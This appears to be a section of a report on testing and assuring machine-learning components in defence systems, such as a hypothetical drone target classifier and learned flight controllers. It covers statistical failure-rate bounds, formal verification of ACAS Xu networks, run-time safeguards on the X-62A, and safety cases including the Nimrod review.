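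A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate from about $3/n$ to about $4.74/n$. After 59,900 trials with one error, testers can claim only that the rate is below 1 in 12,600. To support a limit of 1 in 20,000, they need about 94,900 trials with one error, or about 125,900 with two. They also have to decide before they start how many errors to allow. If they plan on a clean run of 59,900, see one error and then extend the test to 94,900, a classifier with an error rate of exactly 1 in 20,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

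Repairing the fault doesn't restore the count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a bad repair to ordinary software can do unlimited damage, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. For the invented classifier, a repair usually means retraining, which produces a new model, so the count starts again at zero. Because training involves randomness, even retraining on the same data can produce a different model.

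Nobody will run these trials in the air, because at 20 protected objects per mission, 59,900 objects would take about 3,000 missions, the entire working life of six of the invented drones. With recorded images, a computer that needs a tenth of a second per image can finish the set in under two hours. The expensive part is finding and labelling that many separate ambulances, buses and other protected objects.

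For much lower failure rates, testing alone would take too long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, or about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy could expect to wait 1.1 million years for a single failure, and with 10,000 copies they could still expect to wait 114 years.

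Fixing bugs found during testing doesn't help enough either. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which five repairs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. They found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones left for later testing are those that rarely cause failures.

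Despite these results, numerical claims are still possible for some systems. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for a system that receives inputs slowly in service but that testers can run quickly. If it takes one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough for the same target. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that numerical estimates are possible in at least one meaningful case, and that a programme that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk in that case. The invented classifier's 1 in 20,000 is demanding but achievable in theory.

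How low a failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although other writers have often credited them with one. They suggested that when a requirement cannot be shown to be met, society could openly accept a less strict one, at least early in a system's life, instead of claiming more than the evidence supports. That seems more honest than certifying a number nobody has checked, although with a weapon, the people who bear the extra risk may have had no say in accepting it.

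### Dependent samples and reused test sets

The formula counts independent trials, and video supplies very few of them because successive frames are so alike. Suppose testers have 60,000 images of protected objects, made up of 100 frames each of 600 vehicles. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent trials as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per vehicle and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on frames of the same vehicle. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60,000 images are worth about 1,200 independent ones. A clean run would then support a limit of roughly 1 in 400, fifty times looser than the requirement. The remedy is to count vehicles instead of frames, or flights if all the vehicles on a flight share the same haze and camera angle. Developers have to divide the data by flight too. Otherwise neighbouring frames of one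 ambulance can end up in both the training set and the test set, and the classifier gets credit for recognising a vehicle it has already seen.

Reusing a test set can make the best of many versions look better than it is through luck, as can happen with validation data. If ten versions of the invented classifier all have error rates exactly at the limit of 1 in 20,000 and their errors are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one makes no errors on 59,900 independent objects, and the supplier will naturally offer that one for approval. This can happen even if the developer never sees the images and learns only which version passed.

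The Department of Defense expects the independent test set to grow over time, which helps if testers judge each new version on the newly added data. The manual doesn't limit how many versions a supplier may submit. A trusted agent could set a limit, record every attempt and return only a pass or a fail. But if the developer needs the failed images to diagnose a fault, the agent has to hand them over and find replacements, which is difficult for a set of 59,900 images of ambulances and buses.

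### Rare targets

A score can also mislead because the test set contains too many targets. Suppose the invented classifier finds 95% of real targets, a figure called recall, and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, including tractors and sheds. The share of its alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on how common targets are. With recall $s$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of real targets among all objects,

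$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For 100,000 objects, this gives:

| Real targets among all objects | Targets found | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Developers like balanced test sets because they supply plenty of targets for measuring recall, but a buyer who reads "99% of alarms correct" may expect the same result in the field. Over countryside where one object in 1,000 is a real target, the operator would see more than ten false alarms for each correct one. To get back to 99%, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 104,000.

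Accuracy does not reveal this problem, because a classifier that never proposes anything would be right about 99.9% of the objects in the last row. The Department of Defense makes the same point in the guidebook with a terrorism predictor that always predicts no attack. It also describes a chemical alarm whose supplier is rewarded for detecting attacks. Training then raises the false-alarm rate, possibly until no unit can use the alarm, so testers need to know what the developer was trying to maximise.

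Testers can calculate precision for each kind of mission if they measure recall and the false-alarm rate separately. This works as long as the non-targets are similar across missions. For example, a false-alarm rate measured among sheds and hedges is a poor guide to the rate in a scrapyard full of old army lorries.

### Conditions missing from the test data

The $3/n$ bound applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose the invented classifier wrongly proposes 1 in 100,000 protected objects in clear air and 1 in 1,000 in dust. If 1% of the test images are dusty, the overall rate is about 1 in 50,000, which is within the limit. If 20% of images are dusty in a dry season, this distribution shift alone raises the rate to about 1 in 4,800, four times the limit, even though the test images included dust. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could predict a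 program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, or even measure how demanding each environment was to compare them.

One response is to keep a separate estimate for each set of conditions. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide a component's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night with little wind. They count successes and failures in each situation and assign it an uncertainty of $W/(N+W)$, where $N$ is the number of observations and $W$ is usually the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, a situation with 8 observations has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with 198 has 0.01. They then weight the situations by how often each is likely to occur.

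Herd and colleagues tried this on YOLOv12, an object detector they trained on the BDD100K collection of road images. They compared their separate estimates with a single failure rate for all conditions, focusing mainly on the detection of people. The single rate hid both the situations where the detector performed poorly and those with too little data. Road images are only a rough stand-in for a battlefield, where an opponent is trying to change the conditions, but a pooled rate can hide these problems whatever the images show.

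Estimating the failure rate separately for each situation requires more trials. If the hypothetical classifier had to meet its limit in each of eight situations, it would need about 479,000 error-free trials. A programme could set a looser limit for rare situations and keep the same average risk, but this would allow a higher risk for people in those situations, such as an ambulance driver in a dust storm. The method also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, and testers must still identify the relevant situations.

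The remaining option for conditions that nobody foresaw is to watch for them in service. The Department of Defense wants testers to make it possible to detect changes in the data promptly, and to support a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem. The usual technique is to compare recent inputs with the original data. This needs no labels, so it can work during operations if the drone records its images. But it can miss a change in what the images mean. If the enemy starts moving troops in ordinary buses, the images look the same as before, but the correct answers have changed.

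### Simulation as evidence

Simulation appears to avoid many of these limits. A computer can generate millions of scenes, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage, and each comes with the correct answer because the program placed any ambulance in it. People have to label real images. If they mislabel 1 image in 1,000, about 60 of the 59,900 results will be wrong, and a label that repeats the classifier's mistake will hide a real failure.

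The Department of Defense accepts simulation as a complement to live data, provided that the simulator goes through its own verification, validation and accreditation. Its accuracy limits what the results can support. Let $\delta$ be the share of scenes in which the classifier gets the simulated version right but would get the real version wrong. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \delta$$

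If $\delta$, the rate at which simulated and real results disagree, could be as high as 1 in 1,000, even ten million error-free simulated trials can't support a claimed failure rate much below 1 in 1,000. To show by testing that $\delta$ is below 1 in 20,000, testers would need about 59,900 matched pairs of real and simulated scenes with no disagreements, which is as many real scenes as they would have needed without the simulator.

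Littlewood and Strigini made a similar observation about ordinary software in 2011. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so people instead doubted whether they could trust the test equipment and the method of deciding which answers are correct. Learned components add to this doubt because they can respond to features that people never notice. For example, a classifier might recognise simulated ambulances by the unnaturally clean edges that the graphics software gives them.

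Testers have methods for checking a simulator against a small number of live tests, but the Department of Defense concedes in the guidebook that these methods don't work where live data is absent and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Those are the conditions in which programmes most want to use simulation. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the department give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. This would spread the cost of validation over many programmes, but an error in a shared simulator could affect all of them.

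Simulation is more useful for deciding where to test. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) proposes combining evidence from models and tests that differ in realism, and uses the detection of enemy targets as its example. For the invented classifier, testers could run a million scenes in a crude simulator, repeat the thousand with the worst results in a detailed one, and stage the worst twenty with real vehicles. If the drone then proposes a real ambulance as a target, testers have found a real fault, regardless of how crude the first simulator was.

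## Mathematical proof and run-time safeguards

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model or program satisfies a precisely stated property. Tests in the field or in a simulator check one input at a time. If a neural network is small enough and the requirement precise enough, a computer can instead determine whether the requirement holds for every input in a region.

For a neural network $f$ with fixed parameters, the question needs a region $X$ of inputs and a property $P$ that the output must have. A program called a verifier then looks for a violation:

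$$\text{Is there an } x \in X \text{ for which } f(x) \text{ does not satisfy } P\,?$$

If the verifier finds an input in $X$ that violates the property, anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the property holds for all of $X$, including inputs a tester would not try. Often the verifier runs out of time and gives no answer.

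### A proof by hand

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero. Suppose a toy network steers a taxiing aircraft back to the centre line. Its input $x$ is the aircraft's offset, from $-1$ on the far left to $1$ on the far right, and its output $y$ is how hard to steer. It has two ReLUs, $h_1$ and $h_2$:

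$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The approach that takes the least computation is to follow the range of each number through the network. Since $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement because it allows both ReLUs to reach 1 together, which would require the aircraft to be on both sides of the taxiway at once.

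Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If $x \ge 0$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the requirement always holds. If the limit had been 0.8, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as $x = 0.9$.

The best current verifiers work in much the same way, computing bounds quickly and splitting the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose. The number of cases makes this difficult. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them have $2^{300}$ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every network.

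### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers had first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together took up less than 3 megabytes.

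Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. A separate network covers each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network scores five options ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

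Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because a network can misbehave between the simulated points. Their algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. While it searches for a violation of the property being checked, it allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs them. It splits a ReLU into cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough that the rest didn't need splitting.

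| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved on 1 network, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved on 42 networks | 8 and 3.5 hours |
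| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | None given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated on 1 network | 11 hours |

Three more properties, each for a single network, also held. The slowest took 50 hours.

The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network's output differed from the table it was meant to replace, as simulations had already suggested. The plan was to retrain the network, after which any earlier proofs about it would no longer apply.

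The 35 violations in the second row are more awkward. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. That judgement may well be right, but somebody relaxed the requirement after seeing the result, and an outside reviewer should ask who agreed to this and what else the looser requirement permits.

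None of these proofs shows that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That would also require a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work.

### What verifiers can check now

The timings from 2017 are out of date. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The questions include the property in the table that timed out in 2017. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

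The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 194 properties in a set of networks with up to 37 million parameters. These networks perform tasks such as looking up database records and have at most 308 inputs. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, the same tool settled 160 of 200 questions in up to 100 seconds each. The team that set the questions had removed the easy ones. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, whereas a high-definition video frame has about six million. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and large language models commonly have billions.

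Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained this way on small images, where each colour value runs from 0 to 255. One network, trained to tolerate changes of 2 steps in every value, labelled 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that the label was both correct and stable for 66%. When the same design was trained to tolerate changes of 8 steps, it labelled 57% correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35%.

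Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. The runner-up had no such errors, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof is harder to detect. The organisers' long-term goal is therefore to make each tool output a proof that another program can check. Until then, a reviewer can run two verifiers on the same question, preferably ones that use different methods, because several tools build on the winner's techniques.

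### Why pictures are harder

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles and "near" as a range of distances, but nobody can write "ambulance" as a range of pixel values. ACAS Xu also had an earlier lookup table that served as a reference for the right answer.

For images, verifiers usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They start from one correctly labelled picture and show that no small change to its pixels alters the answer. For the invented drone classifier, a verifier might prove that changing every pixel in a particular photograph of an ambulance by up to 2 steps would never make the classifier propose the ambulance as a target. The proof would cover an enormous number of pictures that all look the same to a person, but not a photograph of the same ambulance taken from ten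 metres further left.

One set of 100 questions in the competition deals with a moving camera. The best tools settled 99 of them, but the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A drone moves much further than that between two video frames.

A cleverer approach uses another network in place of the missing definition. In one set of questions, a generator turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The winning tool settled 20 of the 21 questions, finding a violation in 12. This is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and nobody can prove that these include every real vehicle.

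The Department of Defense recommends formal verification as one part of a wider safety argument, but warns that it may not suit functions that interact with the physical world in complex ways. A buyer can reasonably demand proofs for a learned component with a few physical inputs, such as one that controls speed or turning. For a component that interprets camera images, the buyer should expect at most proofs of robustness to small changes in chosen images, and will still need the large independent test set.

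### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but the computer in an aircraft rounds. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. A network adds thousands of terms, and their order can depend on the chip and the software library. The effect is normally very small, but it matters when the output is right at the limit.

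The verifier may also round numbers. Reluplex did, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues had it check its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuild its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. They acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee that they were correct.

The organisers of the 2026 competition ran every claimed counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If an output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, they still gave the tool full points but did not let that result overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on these borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

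The practical remedy is to prove a limit that leaves a margin for rounding errors. Rounding could push the toy steering network's output slightly above its exact limit of 1, but a proof that the output stays below 1.5 leaves plenty of room for that. The supplier must also verify the version that will run on the aircraft, after any compression.

### Limiting what the component can do

When engineers cannot prove enough about a learned component, they can restrict what it can do. A run-time safeguard is a separate mechanism that monitors the component in use and overrides it when the system is about to cross a limit. It consists of a monitor that measures the state of the system, a trusted backup that engineers can check by ordinary methods, and a rule for switching between the component and the backup. The Department of Defense calls this a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to bring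 the system to a safe condition.

Take an invented jet that must never descend below a set height while a learned controller is flying it. The backup simply pulls the nose up. The switching rule has to act early enough, and the height that the jet loses after the switch begins is

$$d = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v+at)^2}{2b}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of descent, $t$ is the delay before the backup takes effect, $a$ is the downward acceleration that the learned controller commands during the delay, and $b$ is the upward acceleration of the backup. Suppose the jet is descending at 100 metres per second, the delay is half a second and the backup pulls up at 20 metres per second squared. If the controller keeps the speed of descent constant during the delay, the jet loses 300 metres. If the controller pushes the nose down at 10 metres per second squared, the jet loses 327 metres, so a switch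 set at 300 metres above the floor would be 27 metres too low. To set the switch safely, the engineer needs to know the largest downward acceleration the controller can command during the delay, but not what the controller has learned.

For the safety of a system not to depend on its learned component, six premises have to be true:

1. The system cannot cause the harm in question while it stays within the limits.
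2. It starts within the limits, in a state from which the backup could keep it there.
3. The monitor measures everything the limits refer to, with an error smaller than the margin.
4. The rule switches while the backup can still recover, whatever the learned component does before the backup takes effect.
5. The backup works when the rule calls on it.
6. The learned component cannot disable, delay or mislead the monitor, the switch or the backup.

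If all six are true, the system stays safe whatever the learned component outputs, and the assurance work shifts from millions of learned parameters to a few simpler parts. Otherwise, safety again depends on the learned component's reliability.

Premises 1 and 3 are easy to satisfy for a height limit, but the Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge in general to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. With the invented classifier, the harm begins with a proposal to strike an ambulance. The backup is easy, since the system can propose nothing, but a monitor that caught every such proposal would have to recognise ambulances, which is the problem the buyer couldn't solve. A monitor could enforce cruder limits, such as blocking any proposal within 500 metres of a mapped hospital, but it would miss a proposal to strike an ambulance on an open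 road.

The department's own guidance is in some tension with premise 6, because it suggests that machine learning could help detect anomalies at run time. A learned monitor may be useful as an extra alarm, but it needs the same evidence as any other learned component if the safety claim relies on it.

Premise 5 can fail even in an aircraft that has been through the official checks. The Department of Defense describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023) of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but before the flight tests, a team carried out an additional hazard analysis. It found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. These issues included faults in the safeguards meant to make it safe to fly a network nobody fully understood. The protection that should have kept the aircraft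 within its flight limits was inadequate, the procedures for handing control between the human and the software were sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control safely to the human was possibly unsafe. The case study covers only one aircraft.

### Learned controllers in a fighter jet

The US Air Force has used this kind of safeguard on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Its Test Pilot School has flown the jet for more than two decades. A 2022 upgrade allowed the jet to run learned flight controllers, which the Air Force calls AI agents.

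According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the X-62A jet flies, machine learning had been off limits because of the high risk and the "lack of independent control". The X-62A has two layers of independent control. The Air Current reports that an automatic system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits, and that the upgrade left the system's core unchanged. Safety pilots on board can also disengage the software.

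This separation lets testers change the learned software often without touching the safeguard. Aviation Week's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that four companies' algorithms flew within 17 hours in early December 2022, under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That pace would hardly have been possible if every new version had needed the kind of evidence that a pilotless aircraft would require.

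*Autonomy for the World*, by the supplier Shield AI, describes training controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error against a score. The controllers fly millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents and must pass three phases of testing before a real flight. I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* cites an official on the DARPA programme who reported no major issues in the first flights but "some differences" from the simulated results.

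The testers then moved on to dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, they began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights.

That is a real achievement, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the two aircraft were little more than a second apart, which left a pilot very little time to notice a mistake and take over. Limits on the jet's own flight don't necessarily keep it away from another aircraft, so safety in those passes probably depended a good deal on the gradual build-up. The pilots never used their switch, but that doesn't show how often a controller ran into the automatic limits. A count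 of those trips would be more informative.

Outsiders can also learn little from the flights about how well the controllers fight. According to Breaking Defense (2024), officials said the controllers "performed well in general" but withheld details such as the win-loss ratio, citing national security. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the jet against a simulated threat as a public show of confidence. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, FlightGlobal reported.

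In the autumn of 2025 the X-62A flew a different task, evading a simulated missile. According to Aerospace America, students at the Test Pilot School took at least five learned controllers through simulations and then about six live flights. The crew took off manually, chose a scenario and a controller on a tablet, and handed over control. They took it back once the jet had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters.

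Even if nothing went wrong on six flights, counting each flight as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 39% per flight. Several controllers also shared those flights.

A human crew was the backup in all these flights. An uncrewed combat aircraft would need an automatic backup, and the X-62A's record can't show that one would work. The Department of Defense recommends the X-62A as a stand-in for testing software before it goes into its final aircraft, but cautions that results from a stand-in may not carry over.

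The opponents' weapons and missiles have been simulated, and the flight limits cover how the aircraft flies, not what it shoots at. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the jet is due to receive a radar so that testers can see whether learned controllers can tell potential threats apart and respond with simulated missiles. A controller could then pick the wrong aircraft while staying within all 200 limits.

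## Safety cases: arguing from evidence to a claim of safety

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Tests, proofs and run-time safeguards each support part of that claim, and the argument has to show why together they are enough. The developer or operator usually writes the safety case, and a buyer or regulator judges it.

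*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this truck, fully laden, stops from 60 km/h within 30 metres on a dry road". Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as the measurements from 40 braking tests. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for instance that the tested trucks came off the ordinary production line and carried a full load.

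An assumption is something the argument needs but the case doesn't support with evidence, such as units replacing worn brake pads on time. Counter-evidence is any fact that weakens a claim or invalidates the reasoning behind it. A mechanic's report that the pads wear out in half the expected time would be counter-evidence, even though all 40 measurements are still correct.

A compliance checklist records whether people did what the rules required. For the invented drone classifier, one line might be "tested on an independent test set", and a programme could truthfully tick it even if the set had no images taken at dusk. A test report gives results and conditions, so a careful reader would notice the gap, but the report doesn't have to explain whether the gap matters, as a safety case does. If the operating envelope includes dusk, the people writing the safety case have to find evidence for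 dusk, argue that the daylight results carry over, or take dusk out of the envelope.

### Building the argument alongside the model

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for learned components that they developed at the University of York. A team works through six stages while it develops the component:

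1. Scoping. The team describes the system, its surroundings and the component's role, and decides which of the system's safety requirements the component has to help meet. For the invented classifier, this is the limit of one wrongful action per 10,000 missions.
2. Safety requirements. The team turns that limit into requirements for the model, such as at most 1 wrong proposal per 20,000 protected objects, and states the range of heights, lighting and dust in which the model must meet them.
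3. Data management. The team specifies and collects the data, and justifies why it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough.
4. Model learning. The developers train the model, test it internally and record the reasons for their design choices.
5. Verification. Testers check the model against its requirements with data that the developers have not used. Formal proofs, where they are possible, also belong here.
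6. Deployment. The team puts the model into the drone, tests it there and shows how the rest of the system copes with its errors.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for one piece of the argument. If it can't, it has to go back and change the model, the data or the requirements. This is the main advantage of building the safety case during development, because a team that writes one afterwards may find that nobody kept the necessary records.

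The method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and produces 34 items of safety evidence, even though the detector ran only in a simulator and in a narrow set of conditions.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. They don't cover the operator's 90% rejection rate, because it isn't a property of the model. A team could therefore complete all six AMLAS stages for the invented classifier without testing one of its most important assumptions. The rejection rate belongs in the safety case for the whole system, which somebody also has to write.

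AMLAS also covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It suits the invented classifier, but not the fighter controllers on the X-62A, which learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A 2025 adaptation, AMLAS-RL, covers that kind of learning. The York group's SACE guidance (2022) extends the AMLAS approach to whole autonomous systems and their surroundings.

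### A compact case for the invented classifier

Suppose the top claim for the invented classifier reads: "In daylight and within the approved region, trained operators using version 7 will act on a wrong proposal of a protected object no more than once per 10,000 missions on average." The supporting claims could look like this, with all the evidence invented too:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
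|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An average mission brings at most 20 protected objects into view | Counts from 300 recorded missions | Future missions resemble the recorded ones | The unit moves from farmland to a city |
| 2. The classifier wrongly proposes at most 1 in 20,000 of them | No errors on 59,900 separate objects | The test images represent the operating envelope | New recordings show a clearly higher error rate |
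| 3. Operators reject at least 90% of wrong proposals | Operators rejected 190 of 200 planted errors | Real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones | Operators miss many of the classifier's own errors |
| 4. Nobody can act on a proposal that an operator has not accepted | Code inspection and tests of the interface | Units don't modify the interface | A log shows an action without an acceptance |
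| 5. The classifier in service is the one the testers approved | A digital fingerprint of its parameters and tests on the drone's own computer | Every drone checks the fingerprint before take-off | One drone is running another version |

Multiplying the figures in the first three claims gives the limit in the top claim. Claims 4 and 5 are needed because this result applies to the real drone only if every proposal passes through an operator and comes from the tested version.

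The weakest inference is the one in claim 3, from planted errors to real ones. Testers plant errors because a good classifier makes few of its own, but planted errors may be easier to recognise than real ones.

About 30 genuine errors could be enough to defeat this inference, even though 200 planted errors seemed to support its conclusion. Suppose the classifier makes 1 error per 1,000 protected objects in dust. The testers run it on 30,000 dusty recordings, collect about 30 genuine errors and show them to the operators, who reject only 18. If operators caught 90% of such errors, the chance of 18 or fewer rejections out of 30 would be about 1 in 65,000.

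If all the classifier's real errors are like these, the operator's true rejection rate is about 60%, and the limit for the classifier tightens from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 80,000. The 59,900 clean trials are too few to support the tighter limit. The programme would have to improve the classifier or the operators and test again, or exclude dust from the operating envelope. A table like this lets a reviewer see which of the five claims has failed and what else depends on it.

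### Defence Standard 00-056 and the Nimrod

The main British standard for the safety of military systems is Defence Standard 00-056, which the Ministry of Defence reissued in 2023. When a contract includes it, the contractor must manage safety and justify its methods, most of which the ministry lets it choose. The standard defines "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", and the ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) repeats this definition. A companion standard, 00-055, covers software, including learned components. In guidance published with the 2007 edition of 00-056, the ministry told contractors to search for counter-evidence throughout a system's life and record it in the safety case.

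On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. The aircraft was lost and all 14 people on board died. It had no learned component, so the accident tests the safety case method without the added difficulty of a neural network.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a very hot air duct close to a fuel tank. The danger had existed for decades, since engineers extended the ducts and later added equipment for refuelling in flight.

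BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, and the ministry's Nimrod team had drawn up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that with proper skill and care they would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He said that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, and that the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left roughly 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that it did not disclose these figures to its customer when it presented the work as complete.

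Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but only weak evidence that the aircraft has no fault that might destroy one of them in the life of a fleet. There was also counter-evidence, because in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. A team looking for reasons the aircraft might be unsafe would have had good cause to re-examine everything near those ducts.

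The Nimrod safety case had most of the outward parts, including a list of hazards, evidence and an outside adviser. It lacked a serious search for what could go wrong, which no format can guarantee. Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended calling them "risk cases", making them shorter, easier to understand and proportionate to the risk, and having the people who know the aircraft do more of the work. The ministry created an independent regulator for military aviation.

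### What JSP 936 adds for AI

JSP 936, a directive the UK Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to defence projects that include AI. One of its examples is object recognition for surveillance, so it would cover the hypothetical classifier. It does not cover ordinary office software where the risk is low.

The ministry says in a cover note that the directive is in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

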